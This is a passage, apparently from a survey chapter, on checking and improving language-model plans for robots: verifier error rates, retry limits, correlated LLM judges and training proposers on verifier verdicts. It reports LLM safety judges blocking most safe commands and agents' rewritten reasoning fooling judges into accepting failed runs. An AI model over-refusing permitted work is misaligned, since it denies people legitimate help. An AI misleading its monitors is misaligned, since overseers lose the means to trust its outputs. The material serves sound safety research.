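Revision loops also stall or end in a bad plan when a repair breaks something else. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) describes a task in which two trucks had to drive to their targets in parallel. After the checking tool reported a possible collision, the language model sent one truck after the other. The new plan was safe and passed the check, but the researchers counted it as a failure because the trucks no longer drove in parallel, as the user had asked.

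Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, worked out when another repair is likely to do more harm than good. Let *Q* be the share of plans that are currently correct, α the chance that a repair fixes a bad plan, and β the chance that it spoils a good one. If the system revises every plan once, the new share is

*Q*′ = *Q*(1 − β) + (1 − *Q*)α

A revision raises the share of correct plans, *Q*, on average only while *Q* is below α / (α + β), where α is the chance that the revision fixes an incorrect plan and β is the chance that it breaks a correct one. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, for example, the limit is 0.75, and further revision lowers *Q* on average when *Q* is above that limit.

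Wu and colleagues tested repair on school mathematics problems under conditions designed to make it do damage. Five compulsory rounds lowered the share of correct answers from 70.0% to 11.6%. In more favourable conditions, five rounds raised it from 74.0% to 87.5%. The loop at the start of this section avoids such damage if its verifier is exact, because it stops as soon as a plan passes and never revises a good one.

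When the verifier is less reliable, the system can keep the best plan so far. In the version by Wu and colleagues, the verifier judges each candidate eight times, and a new candidate replaces the saved one only if it receives at least five more approvals than the saved one. With a verifier that could barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, this rule left 79.3% of answers correct, compared with 80.3% without repair and 5.7% after five compulsory rounds of repair.

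Saving a valid plan is useful even with an exact verifier if the system keeps revising after the plan passes. When the system by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues stopped at the first valid plan, 71.3% of its final plans were valid. When it kept revising in search of the shortest plan, 63.2% were, because some revisions broke plans that had already passed. The system could have kept each valid plan and replaced it only with a shorter one that also passed.

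Finally, the proposer may be too weak to write a complete, working plan even when feedback identifies the faulty step. The 7B model in Xu and colleagues' tests stayed below 20% with every kind of help, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning, another small model, rose only from 6% to 19% on the Logistics tasks.

Smaller corrections may be easier to make. *Deliberate Planning in Language Models with Symbolic Representation* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each action as soon as the model proposes it and returns an error message if the action is impossible. The system explores several partial plans at once and keeps the most promising. With GPT-4.1, it solved 54.2% of 120 Blocks World problems, compared with 20.8% without the corrections. With GPT-4o-mini, the full system solved 21.6%, and none of the problems that needed ten or more steps.

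## When the verifier is wrong

A revision loop stops at the first plan that passes, so if the verifier sometimes passes unsafe plans, the loop may stop at an unsafe one. How often this happens depends on the verifier's error rates, how many proposals are safe, and how many attempts the system allows.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A *false acceptance* is an unsafe plan that the verifier passes, and a *false rejection* is a safe plan that it rejects. "Unsafe" means unsafe in the real kitchen or on the real road, so even a sound verifier can accept an unsafe plan if a rule is missing or mistranslated.

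Let *p* be the chance that a proposed plan is safe, *t* the chance that a safe plan passes, and *f* the chance that an unsafe plan passes. A proposal is safe and passes with probability *tp*, and it is unsafe and passes with probability *f*(1 − *p*). The share of accepted plans that are unsafe is therefore

*f*(1 − *p*) / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose the verifier correctly judges 95% of safe plans and 95% of unsafe plans, so *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05. The table shows what happens to 10,000 proposals.

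| Safe proposals (*p*) | Safe plans that pass | Unsafe plans that pass | Unsafe share of accepted plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 5% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 84% |

With the same verifier, a pass is good evidence in the first row and nearly worthless in the last.

On the DESPITE benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that among models that finished more than 90% of the tasks, between 48% and 81% of the completed plans were safe. With this verifier, 5.4% of the plans that pass would be unsafe when *p* is 48%, and 1.2% when *p* is 81%. But these values of *p* are averages over many tasks. On a task where the model nearly always overlooks the same hazard, *p* is close to zero, and most of the plans that pass are unsafe.

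### What extra attempts do

For a task with *p* = 0.1, a single attempt releases an unsafe plan 4.5% of the time. Usually it releases nothing, and the loop tries again, which gives the verifier another chance to make a mistake.

Write *a* = *tp* for the chance that an attempt produces an accepted safe plan, and *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) for the chance that it produces any accepted plan. The loop succeeds on attempt *i* if the first *i* − 1 plans fail the check and the next one is safe and passes, which has probability (1 − *s*)^(*i*−1) × *a*. Adding this up over *N* attempts gives

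*S*ₙ = (*a* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives this formula for systems that draw *N* candidates and pick one at random from those the verifier accepts. A loop that stops at the first accepted plan has the same odds if the attempts are independent. The first factor, *a*/*s*, is the share of accepted plans that are safe. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. Because *a*/*s* does not depend on *N*, drawing more candidates cannot raise the success rate above it.

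| Attempts allowed | Releases a safe plan | Releases an unsafe plan | Releases nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.5% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 24.7% | 11.7% | 63.6% |
| 10 | 52.8% | 25.0% | 22.1% |
| No limit | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

Allowing ten attempts instead of one makes the system far more useful but raises the chance of releasing an unsafe plan from 4.5% to about 25%.

Across a mixture of tasks, the unsafe share of released plans also grows with the number of attempts. Suppose *p* is 0.9 on half of the tasks and 0.01 on the other half. About 6% of the released plans are unsafe with one attempt per task, and about 27% with up to ten. The share grows because the easy tasks nearly always finish on the first attempt, so the later attempts go mostly to tasks on which the model rarely writes a safe plan.

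### The ceiling in code and mathematics

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already found this ceiling in programming. They had language models write programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary unit tests, then ran a much larger set of tests to check whether the program was correct. For many weaker models, even an unlimited number of attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of the programs that passed the unit tests were wrong.

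They also penalized mistakes. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the verifier lost a fixed number of points, and returning no program earned 0. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. With a large enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

The formula helps to explain these results. With a cost of *c* per unsafe plan, a released plan is worth *a*/*s* − *c*(1 − *a*/*s*) on average, which is positive only if

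*c* < *tp* / (*f*(1 − *p*))

For the task with *p* = 0.1, even one attempt is too many if an accident is more than about 2.1 times as bad as finishing the task is good. This threshold does not depend on *N*, so if all tasks were equally hard, more attempts would either always help or always hurt. A limit of five attempts can be best only because tasks vary in difficulty. The first few attempts finish the easy tasks, and later ones mostly add mistakes on the hard ones.

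Problem difficulty was uneven in Iyengar's mathematics data, as it was for GPT-4's fresh guesses in Blocks World. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time on average, but it almost never solved 44 of the 128 tested.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured the effect of verifier errors on school mathematics by flipping verdicts at random. A small model answered 20.9% of the questions correctly with one attempt. With 32 attempts and a perfect verifier, it answered 77.2% correctly. Flipping 10% of the verdicts cut this to 53.1%, and flipping 30% cut it to 28.7%. If all the questions were equally hard, the formula would give a maximum of about 70% with 10% of verdicts flipped, so varying difficulty probably accounts for much of the further drop to 53.1%.

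*f* changes when the proposer improves. On one programming benchmark, Iyengar found that the ordinary tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues reported that weaker models have more false positives, but they measured a different quantity, the share of accepted programs that are wrong. A stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, but each one is more likely to pass the tests. An error rate measured with a weaker proposer may therefore be too low for a stronger one.

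### From answers to plans

Neither study tested safety plans. Stroebl and colleagues used only code, and Iyengar used mathematics, science questions, code and software-engineering agents. The algebra applies to any verifier with a non-zero *f*, but the error rates and optimal numbers of attempts from these studies do not carry over to robots or power grids.

Iyengar's measure of success also counts a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. This is reasonable in mathematics. But a robot that receives no plan usually stands still, while a wrong plan can cause a fire, so a retry limit that is best by this measure may be too high.

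The assumption of independent attempts fits a loop that requests fresh plans better than one that returns feedback. Feedback can raise *p* from one round to the next, but it covers only the rules that the verifier checks. Suppose a kitchen verifier enforces the stove rule but has no rule about toddlers. Of the model's plans, 60% leave the stove on, 30% put the hot pot within the toddler's reach, and 10% are safe. The verifier rejects the first group and passes the rest, so 75% of the accepted plans endanger the toddler. Feedback would turn some of the stove plans into plans that pass, but it would not cover the danger to the toddler.

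In this example, running the verifier, VAL, again on the same plan gives the same wrong verdict. Repeating a check can help only if its errors vary between runs.

### Asking more judges

A language model acting as a verifier can give different verdicts on the same plans. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* reports that when GPT-5-mini judged the same set of plans three times, the success rates it gave for one scheduling task differed by 12 percentage points. A designer might hope to remove such errors by taking a majority vote among several judges.

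Let *T*ₖ be the chance that a majority of *k* judges accepts a correct answer, and *F*ₖ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Iyengar proved that *k* judges give a lower precision ceiling than one judge exactly when

*F*ₖ / *F*₁ > *T*ₖ / *T*₁

that is, when voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. In an example from the paper, 60% of wrong answers each fool a judge 75% of the time, and the rest fool a judge 5% of the time. A single judge accepts 47% of the wrong answers, but a very large panel accepts 60%, since any answer that fools most judges wins the vote. If both accept 90% of correct answers and 40% of all answers are correct, the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%.

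Iyengar then tested the condition on verdicts from eight language-model judges, calling one at random each time.

| | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wrong answers accepted, nine calls instead of one | × 1.052 | × 0.75 |
| Change in correct answers accepted | × 1.026 | × 1.07 |
| Average ceiling over the tasks | 71.7% before, 71.8% after | 56.9% before, 63.8% after |

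On the mathematics problems, the condition held in the pooled data and on 61% of the individual tasks, but the average ceiling hardly changed. Extra judges wasted computation there but did little harm, while on the science questions they helped. The mathematics judges shared many mistakes. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

Choosing judges from different companies does not remove this problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is approximately

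*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With *k* = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a similar figure for ten other judges, which were worth about 3.5, and found that changing the model family, the style of prompt or the random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors.

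### Why the top score is often too high

When a system scores several plans and releases the one with the highest score, that score is likely to be too high. Each score contains some error, and a plan is more likely to come first if the error raised its score. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average amount by which the best of *K* candidates is overrated:

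(1 − *h*²) × σ × κ

σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and *h*² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the candidates. κ is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. Suppose a simulator gives soup plans safety margins with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and half of the variance is simulator error. The best of ten plans has a margin that is overrated by about 3 °C, and the best of a hundred by about 5 °C.

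In this calculation, the winner is still a better plan than average, and the only danger is that someone relies on the margin the verifier gave it. The danger is greater when the verifier's errors are concentrated in certain kinds of plan. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a scoring model is accurate and well calibrated on past data, yet the option it ranks highest is worthless. The model is wrong only about options that are rare in the data, and maximizing the score selects one of them.

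This probably explains why the driving planner PDM-Closed did much worse when it chose among 8,505 trajectories instead of 15. The planner assumes that other cars will keep a constant velocity, so if a car ahead is braking, the forecast shows empty road where the car will actually be. Few ordinary trajectories enter that space, but a large enough pool contains one that does, and the planner gives it a high score for progress.

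A pass-or-fail threshold selects for errors too. Suppose a soup plan really peaks at 91 °C, one degree over the limit, and the simulator's error has a standard deviation of one degree. The plan passes about 16% of the time. When it passes, the simulator has underestimated the temperature by 1.53 degrees on average, so the plan appears to peak about half a degree below the limit.

Whether the top-scoring answer is a good choice depends on the scorer. In Iyengar's data, the answer scored highest by a combination of weak verifiers was right for 86% to 93% of the mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for answers selected by judges. On the science questions, the same method was right about 43% of the time, worse than a single call to a judge.

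A judge with good average accuracy may separate hard tasks from easy ones very well but still be unable to rank the plans for a single task. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of a judge that ties four candidates for first place, which makes the final choice random. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges were less accurate at picking the one sound run out of several than at comparing two.

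### Language models as safety judges

A language model can be useful as a verifier because it can notice hazards that nobody wrote a rule for. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) gives the example of a robot that pours water into a closed container. A formal checker passes this plan unless the domain file records whether containers are closed, but a language model already has the relevant knowledge. In their system, a language model reviews each action together with up to five actions on either side. It can find a missing or misplaced step, but when it reviews the robot leaving the kitchen, it would not see that the robot switched on a burner twenty steps earlier. The study measured how closely the corrected plans matched reference plans, so it gives no error rates for safety.

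Information can also be missing from the request. "Bring the bottle to the person" breaks no rule, but its safety depends on what is in the bottle and who the person is. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, tested language models and rule-based systems on 230 commands of this kind. A system could authorize a command, reject it or ask for more information. In the table, rejecting a command and asking for more information both count as blocking it.

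| System | Unsafe commands authorized, of 100 | Safe commands blocked, of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 0 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0 | 73 |
| SELP (temporal-logic rules) | 26 | 12 |
| RoboGuard (temporal-logic rules) | 39 | 21 |
| SafeGate (the researchers' system) | 0 | 6 |

Both judges blocked every dangerous command, but Gemini also blocked nearly nine in ten safe ones. SafeGate has GPT-4o list possible hazards, matches them to templates written by people, and applies fixed rules to decide. It had the best results, though the same team wrote the templates and the benchmark. The test covers commands, not plans, so it does not measure how often a judge would miss a dangerous step in the middle of a long sequence.

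In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) had four models look for faulty steps in recordings of people controlling a household robot. In a single pass, the models caught 68% to 80% of the faulty steps, and 85% to 100% of the steps they flagged were faulty. Most of the faults were redundant, missing or irrelevant actions, such as picking up a remote control while cooking, and few were dangerous.

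The longer a safe plan is, the more likely a verifier is to raise a false alarm on at least one of its actions. Gemini-3-pro wrongly flagged 23% of the safe actions in the CAPSafe tests. If those mistakes were independent, a safe plan of ten actions would pass only 0.77¹⁰, or about 7%, of the time.

Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in driving. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, they showed two small open models a camera image with a planned trajectory drawn on it and asked whether the trajectory was safe. Qwen3-VL-8B flagged 4.6% of the trajectories that led to a collision within 2.5 seconds, and Cosmos-Reason2-8B flagged 39.1%. They wrongly flagged only 0.3% and 1.9% of the safe trajectories, respectively.

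Language models therefore have no typical error rate as safety judges. Depending on the model and the task, *f* ranges from about zero to 95%, and *t* from 12% to nearly 100%. Designers have to measure both for the judge they intend to use.

### Hiding the proposer's reasons from the judge

A language model's plan often comes with an explanation, which may mislead a judge that reads it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions could make judges accept many more failed runs.

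RuleGraph, a planning system that Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, keeps the explanation from the judge. The planner still has to explain how its plan avoids each danger, but the judge receives only the plan and the rules. The system, published in October 2026, works in five steps:

1. A language model turns six general principles, such as never harming anyone, into rules about the objects in the scene.
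2. It splits the instruction into sub-tasks, and a judge removes those that are harmful, alone or in combination.
3. The remaining sub-tasks become the goal.
4. For each relevant rule, a separate node of a graph writes a plan to reach this goal. A simulator checks that the actions are possible, and the judge checks the plan against that one rule. The node can revise its plan several times.
5. The system merges the nodes in pairs, and each merged node writes a plan that must obey both sets of rules. This continues until one plan satisfies every rule.

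The researchers tested it on 97 long instructions, most of which hide a harmful request among harmless ones. A system handled an instruction correctly if it completed all the harmless parts and none of the harmful ones. All the systems used GPT-4o.

| System | Harmful outcome in the plan | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, one judge | 14 of 97 | 18 of 97 |
| RoboGuard | 9 of 97 | 16 of 97 |
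| SafePlan | 5 of 97 | 19 of 97 |
| RuleGraph with a single node for all rules | 2 of 97 | 65 of 97 |
| RuleGraph | 0 of 97 | 81 of 97 |

Every harmful plan that RoboGuard passed traced back to a wrong temporal-logic rule, such as one that forbade switching the oven off.

The single-node version has no graph, yet it handled 65 instructions correctly, compared with 18 for the ordinary judge. Splitting the instruction and removing the harmful parts before planning therefore seems to matter more than the graph. Taheri and colleagues report no test in which the judge could read the planner's explanation, so the effect of hiding it is unknown. Hiding it is still a sensible precaution, and it requires no extra computation because the judge has less to read.

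Zero failures in 97 instructions is compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. RuleGraph's planner and judge use the same model, so they may overlook the same hazards. The attacks in the test came from people and programs trying to fool the system. This makes it a hard test of one kind of danger, but it provides little evidence of how often the judge would miss an ordinary oversight, such as a stove left on.

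### Comparing the remedies

The odds that an accepted plan is unsafe are

(*f* / *t*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

A remedy applied to the verifier therefore works only if it lowers *f* by a larger factor than *t*. The table shows the effect of some remedies on the earlier task, with *p* = 0.1. The rates for the stricter threshold are invented.

| Verifier | *t* | *f* | Unsafe share of accepted plans |
|---|---|---|---|
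| One check | 0.95 | 0.05 | 32% |
| Two checks with independent errors, both must pass | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 2.4% |
| Two checks with errors correlated at 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.021 | 17% |
| One check with a stricter threshold | 0.60 | 0.01 | 13% |

A second, independent check is by far the best of these options, but the correlation Kohli measured between language models would remove most of its advantage. Combining different kinds of verifier is more promising. A formal checker stays accurate on long plans, a simulator can detect a temperature that rises too fast, and a language model may account for the toddler. Even so, a checker and a simulator that use the same list of rules will both miss any hazard the list leaves out.

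A stricter threshold requires no new verifier, but it rejects more safe plans, and the system may then make more attempts. A system that chooses between plans can also set a threshold on the difference between their scores. *Greedy Decoding Hides Good Plans* (2026) describes a driving system that keeps the planner's default trajectory unless the verifier scores another one higher by more than a set margin. This prevents small scoring errors from changing the plan, but it helps only if the default is reasonably safe.

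Allowing fewer attempts reduces the number of unsafe plans released, but more tasks end without a plan. The share of released plans that are unsafe stays the same on a single task, but it falls across a mixture of tasks because the system stops sooner on the ones it cannot solve. With three attempts instead of ten, the loop in the earlier table releases an unsafe plan 11.7% of the time instead of 25.0%, and a safe one 24.7% of the time instead of 52.8%.

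Calibration sets the threshold using plans whose outcomes are known. Marques and colleagues ran thousands of trajectories in a driving simulator, recorded which ones led to a collision, and chose the threshold so that the judge should miss at most 10% of those. They calibrated safe and unsafe trajectories separately, because otherwise the much more common safe ones would dominate the calibration. The method, conformal prediction, is closely related to the one SCP-NL2TL uses for translated rules.

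| Judge | Collisions flagged | False alarms on safe trajectories | Unsafe share of accepted trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, uncalibrated | 4.6% | 0.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen, calibrated | 89.6% | 51.8% | 4.0% |
| Cosmos, uncalibrated | 39.1% | 1.9% | 10.7% |
| Cosmos, calibrated | 88.4% | 44.5% | 3.9% |

The last column applies the formula at the start of this section to a test set in which 16.2% of trajectories were unsafe. Uncalibrated Qwen was barely better than no judge. With calibration, the unsafe share fell by about three quarters, but the judge refused half of the safe trajectories.

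Moving the threshold was not enough. When the researchers calibrated Qwen's own yes-or-no probabilities, it flagged 99.2% of the collisions but also 95.6% of the safe trajectories, because those probabilities hardly distinguished the two. Calibration can establish a judge's error rate, but it cannot add information that the judge's score lacks. The researchers got better results from a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

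The guarantee also holds only for trajectories that resemble the calibration set, and a retry loop changes which trajectories the judge checks. If a judge misses 10% of unsafe plans and its errors are independent, a proposer that submits ten different unsafe plans for the same task has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one through. It is safer to calibrate the whole loop by running it on labelled tasks with the same proposer and retry limit, counting how often it releases an unsafe plan, and repeating the measurement whenever the proposer changes.

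## Training the proposer on the verifier's verdicts

Rejecting a bad plan does not change the language model that wrote it, so the model may make the same mistake on the next task. Researchers therefore also use verdicts to improve the proposer, so that more plans pass on the first attempt. They can fine-tune the model on plans that passed, use the verifier's result as a reward, or have software rewrite the prompt.

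### Fine-tuning on plans that passed

Yang and colleagues used the first method on robot programs, keeping those that passed the model checker and fine-tuning the model on them. Fine-tuning makes the kept plans more probable by minimizing

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(planᵢ | taskᵢ)

where *N* is the number of plans and *p* is the probability that the model gives a plan after reading its task.

Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, showed that training on a few accepted plans can improve a proposer. The open model Qwen3-14B can answer with or without reasoning at length first. With reasoning and up to eight attempts per problem, it found plans that VAL accepted for 24 of 32 Blocksworld problems. Salas then trained the same model to write those 24 plans without reasoning. On 80 new problems, it produced 57 valid plans without reasoning, compared with 1 before training and 30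 with reasoning. Eight repeats with different random seeds produced between 45 and 70 valid plans.

How much the verifier contributed to the gain is less certain. Salas also trained one version on plans that the model had picked itself, 20 of 24 of which were valid, and another on randomly chosen plans in the right format, 15 of which were valid. Across eight seeds, the version trained with VAL solved 39% of another set of problems, compared with 36% for the version trained on the model's picks and 27% for the one trained on random plans. These differences varied too much between seeds to be statistically reliable. Much of the gain may have come from practice with the format and the usual moves, which even faulty examples can teach.

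### Rewards for failed plans

Reinforcement learning also uses the plans that fail. In group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of *K* plans for the same task, and the verifier's result gives each plan a reward *r*. The system compares each reward with the group's average:

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*_K) / *K*

Training makes plans with a positive *A* more probable and plans with a negative *A* less probable. If the reward depends only on whether a plan passes, and every plan for a task fails, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Graded rewards avoid this by scoring some failures higher than others.

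*SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) has five levels. The table applies them to plans for the soup, with Plan B as the reference solution.

| Verdict | Reward | Example | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | Plan B | 1 |
| Goal not reached | −0.4 to −0.1 | Heat the soup, switch the stove off and stop | −0.25 |
| Impossible action | −0.6 to −0.3 | Switch the stove on and wait, with the pot still on the counter | −0.51 |
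| Safety rule broken | −0.9 to −0.6 | Plan A | −0.69 |
| Unreadable | −1 | An apology instead of a plan | −1 |

Within the two middle failure levels, the reward depends on how far the plan gets before its first violation. Plan A breaks the stove rule at step 5, and the reference solution has seven steps, so the plan's reward is −0.9 + 0.3 × 5/7 = −0.69. Dividing by the reference solution's length rather than the plan's own stops the model from raising its score by writing shorter plans. For a missed goal, the reward depends on the share of goal conditions that the plan achieved.

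The five rewards average −0.29, so training would strongly favour Plan B (*A* = 1.29) and discourage Plan A (*A* = −0.40). If Plan B were not in the group, training would favour the plan that heats the soup and stops, which is at least safe.

Fan and colleagues state that a more serious type of failure always earns less, but their published reward ranges overlap. An impossible plan that nearly reaches the end can earn −0.3, while a safe plan that achieves none of the goal earns −0.4. Plans that break a safety rule still never earn more than either of these types.

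### SafeGen-LLM's results

Fan and colleagues added safety rules, written in PDDL3, to four standard planning domains (Blocksworld, Ferry, Grippers and Spanner). One rule requires a certain block to be on the table before another, and one forbids the robot to use a particular gripper. A conventional planner solved the problems, and VAL confirmed that each solution reached the goal and obeyed the rules. The researchers fine-tuned the models on these solutions, then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO with eight plans per problem, moving gradually from easy problems to hard ones.

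They tested each model on 50 new problems per domain. The table gives averages over the four domains.

| Model and stage | Success | Impossible action | Safety rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 1% | 60% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 87% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen3-14B, then GRPO | 95.5% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Llama-8B, untrained | 0% | 40.5% | 4% |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuned | 72% | 18% | 6.5% |
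| Llama-8B, then GRPO | 85.5% | 11% | 2% |

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the success, and GRPO removed most of the remaining safety violations. Llama-8B's plans broke more safety rules after fine-tuning than before, probably because most of its earlier plans were unreadable or failed before breaking a rule.

Both models had trained on all four domains, although the paper describes these results as cross-domain generalization. It reports no results for an unseen domain. In the nearest test, Qwen3-14B received the same problems in plain English instead of PDDL. Success fell to 84%, and safety violations rose from 0.5% to 4%.

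The claim to outperform frontier models is also weak, because the comparison was with GPT-5 Nano, a small model. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 solved all 96 problems from a set that the researchers considered too complex for their own models.

### SLoSa and low-power robots

A robot that plans on board needs a model that fits its memory and battery. In *SLoSa* (October 2026), Xu, Fan and colleagues, an overlapping team, trained three compact models for this purpose. They used the same four domains and two stages, but kept a training problem only if its safety rule made the original plan fail and a safe alternative existed. The soup errand would qualify, because the stove rule rules out Plan A but allows Plan B.

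The choice of training problems had a large effect. A 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on plans without safety rules reached the goal on 17.5% of problems, and 80% of those plans broke a rule. When fine-tuned on SLoSa's training problems, it reached the goal on 59.5%, and only 0.8% of those plans broke a rule. A mixture in which half the rules made no difference to the plan did nearly as well. The model trained on it reached the goal on 56% of problems, and 5.4% of those plans broke a rule.

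SLoSa's verifier checks, in order, whether the plan is readable, whether every action is possible, whether the plan follows the safety rules, and whether it reaches the goal. The first failure determines the verdict. The rewards follow the same order, so a plan with an impossible action gets a lower reward (−0.9 to −0.7) than one that breaks a safety rule (−0.6 to −0.4). SafeGen-LLM ranks these two failures the other way round. Xu and colleagues argue that an impossible plan is worse because it has no complete run to check. By their formula, Plan A would get −0.43 and waiting with the pot on the counter would get −0.79, although only Plan A leaves a burner unattended. Neither study compared the two orders directly.

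The table shows success on 200 test problems and the cost of running each model on a Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots.

| Model | Fine-tuned | Then GRPO | Average power | Energy per plan | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.0% | 70.5% | 17.9 W | 316 J | 18.3 s |
| Llama-8B | 62.0% | 74.0% | 23.1 W | 355 J | 15.9 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.0% | 76.0% | 26.4 W | 581 J | 22.0 s |

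The paper's energy figure is roughly power multiplied by time for each plan the model writes, although the paper labels it as energy per accepted plan. If 70.5% of plans pass, the smallest model uses about 450 joules per passing plan, which a 1,000-watt burner uses in less than half a second. The figures exclude the energy used for training and checking. For a moving robot, the 18-second wait is a bigger problem than the energy.

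After GRPO, at most 0.5% of plans counted as safety violations, but another 18% to 25% contained an impossible action, so the verifier never tested them against the safety rules. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 solved only 26.5% and 31% of the problems, but they had not been trained on these domains and answered without written reasoning. Training evidently helps a great deal on a fixed set of tasks, but this comparison is not evidence that the small models plan better in general.

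### Rewriting the prompt

A developer who cannot change a model's parameters can still change its prompt. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LAD-VF*, a study from September 2025, automated this for GPT-4o and a wheeled robot:

1. GPT-4o writes driving plans as small automata.
2. The model checker NuSMV tests each plan against the safety rules.
3. The system computes the loss, which is the number of broken rules divided by the total. Breaking 3 of 15 rules gives 0.2.
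4. A language model explains how the prompt contributed to the failures, and another rewrites it.

The researchers repeated this ten times, with 20 plans each time. The safety score is 1 minus the loss.

| Method | Safety score on test tasks |
|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 0.32 |
| Worked examples written by people | 0.80 |
| Refined prompt | 0.86 |
| Refined prompt with worked examples | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuning on the verifier's rankings | 0.98 |

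Fine-tuning scored highest, but refining the prompt took less than half as many samples, and people can read the changes to the prompt. The paper is inconsistent about whether these tests used 3 rules or 15. With 10 rules, refining the prompt raised the score from 0.37 to 0.71.

The loss counts every rule equally and ignores task completion, so a robot that never moved would satisfy at least 12 of the 15 rules on the paper's full list and score at least 0.8. One of the rules is

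**G**(pedestrian → **F** stop)

which requires the robot to stop eventually after seeing a pedestrian, but not before reaching the person. Another rule on the list forbids moving forward with a pedestrian present. Yet the step-by-step demonstration on the robot refined the prompt against the first rule alone.

### New domains, names and sizes

A proposer that has learned to plan safely should be able to handle unfamiliar tasks, not just problems like those it was trained on. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, tested this by fine-tuning a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40,000 solved problems from ten planning domains. The fine-tuned model produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains, but for none of the 500 problems from two unseen domains.

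The researchers also trained a version with VAL's verdict as the reward. They started from a model that produced valid plans 51.9% of the time, and training raised this to about 80% after half a pass through the training data. This took fewer passes than fine-tuning on reference plans, though each pass took about five times as long. This version also scored zero on the unseen domains.

The model's plans there mostly had correct syntax and rarely contained impossible actions, but they went in circles and never reached the goal. The model had apparently learned to apply a domain's rules better than it had learned to make progress under them.

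Small changes in presentation also reduced the share of valid plans. When Belcamino and colleagues replaced the names of actions and objects with arbitrary codes, in both training and testing, that share fell from 82.9% to 71.4%. In one domain, Maintenance, it fell from 98% to zero. Removing the timestamps and brackets from plans reduced success in Blocksworld from 90% to 4%, and training on VAL's verdicts raised it to 92%. The reward can therefore correct a weakness in familiar domains without improving results in new ones.

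Larger problems cause a similar drop. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on optimal plans for three to five blocks. It solved every test problem of that size, but only 59% with six blocks, 14% with eight and 6% with ten. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations could still tell whether an action was allowed on the larger problems, but it was much less accurate at telling which block was on top of which. The planner had therefore learned part of the world model, but not enough to plan with more blocks.

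Two studies found better transfer. The prompt that LAD-VF refined for outdoor driving scored 0.90 on that task, 0.88 on an indoor delivery robot and 0.85 on a robot arm. The fine-tuned model also scored 0.90 on driving, but fell to 0.63 on the delivery robot and 0.75 on the arm. However, people supplied the new rules for each robot, and the paper lists only two rules for delivery and one for the arm.

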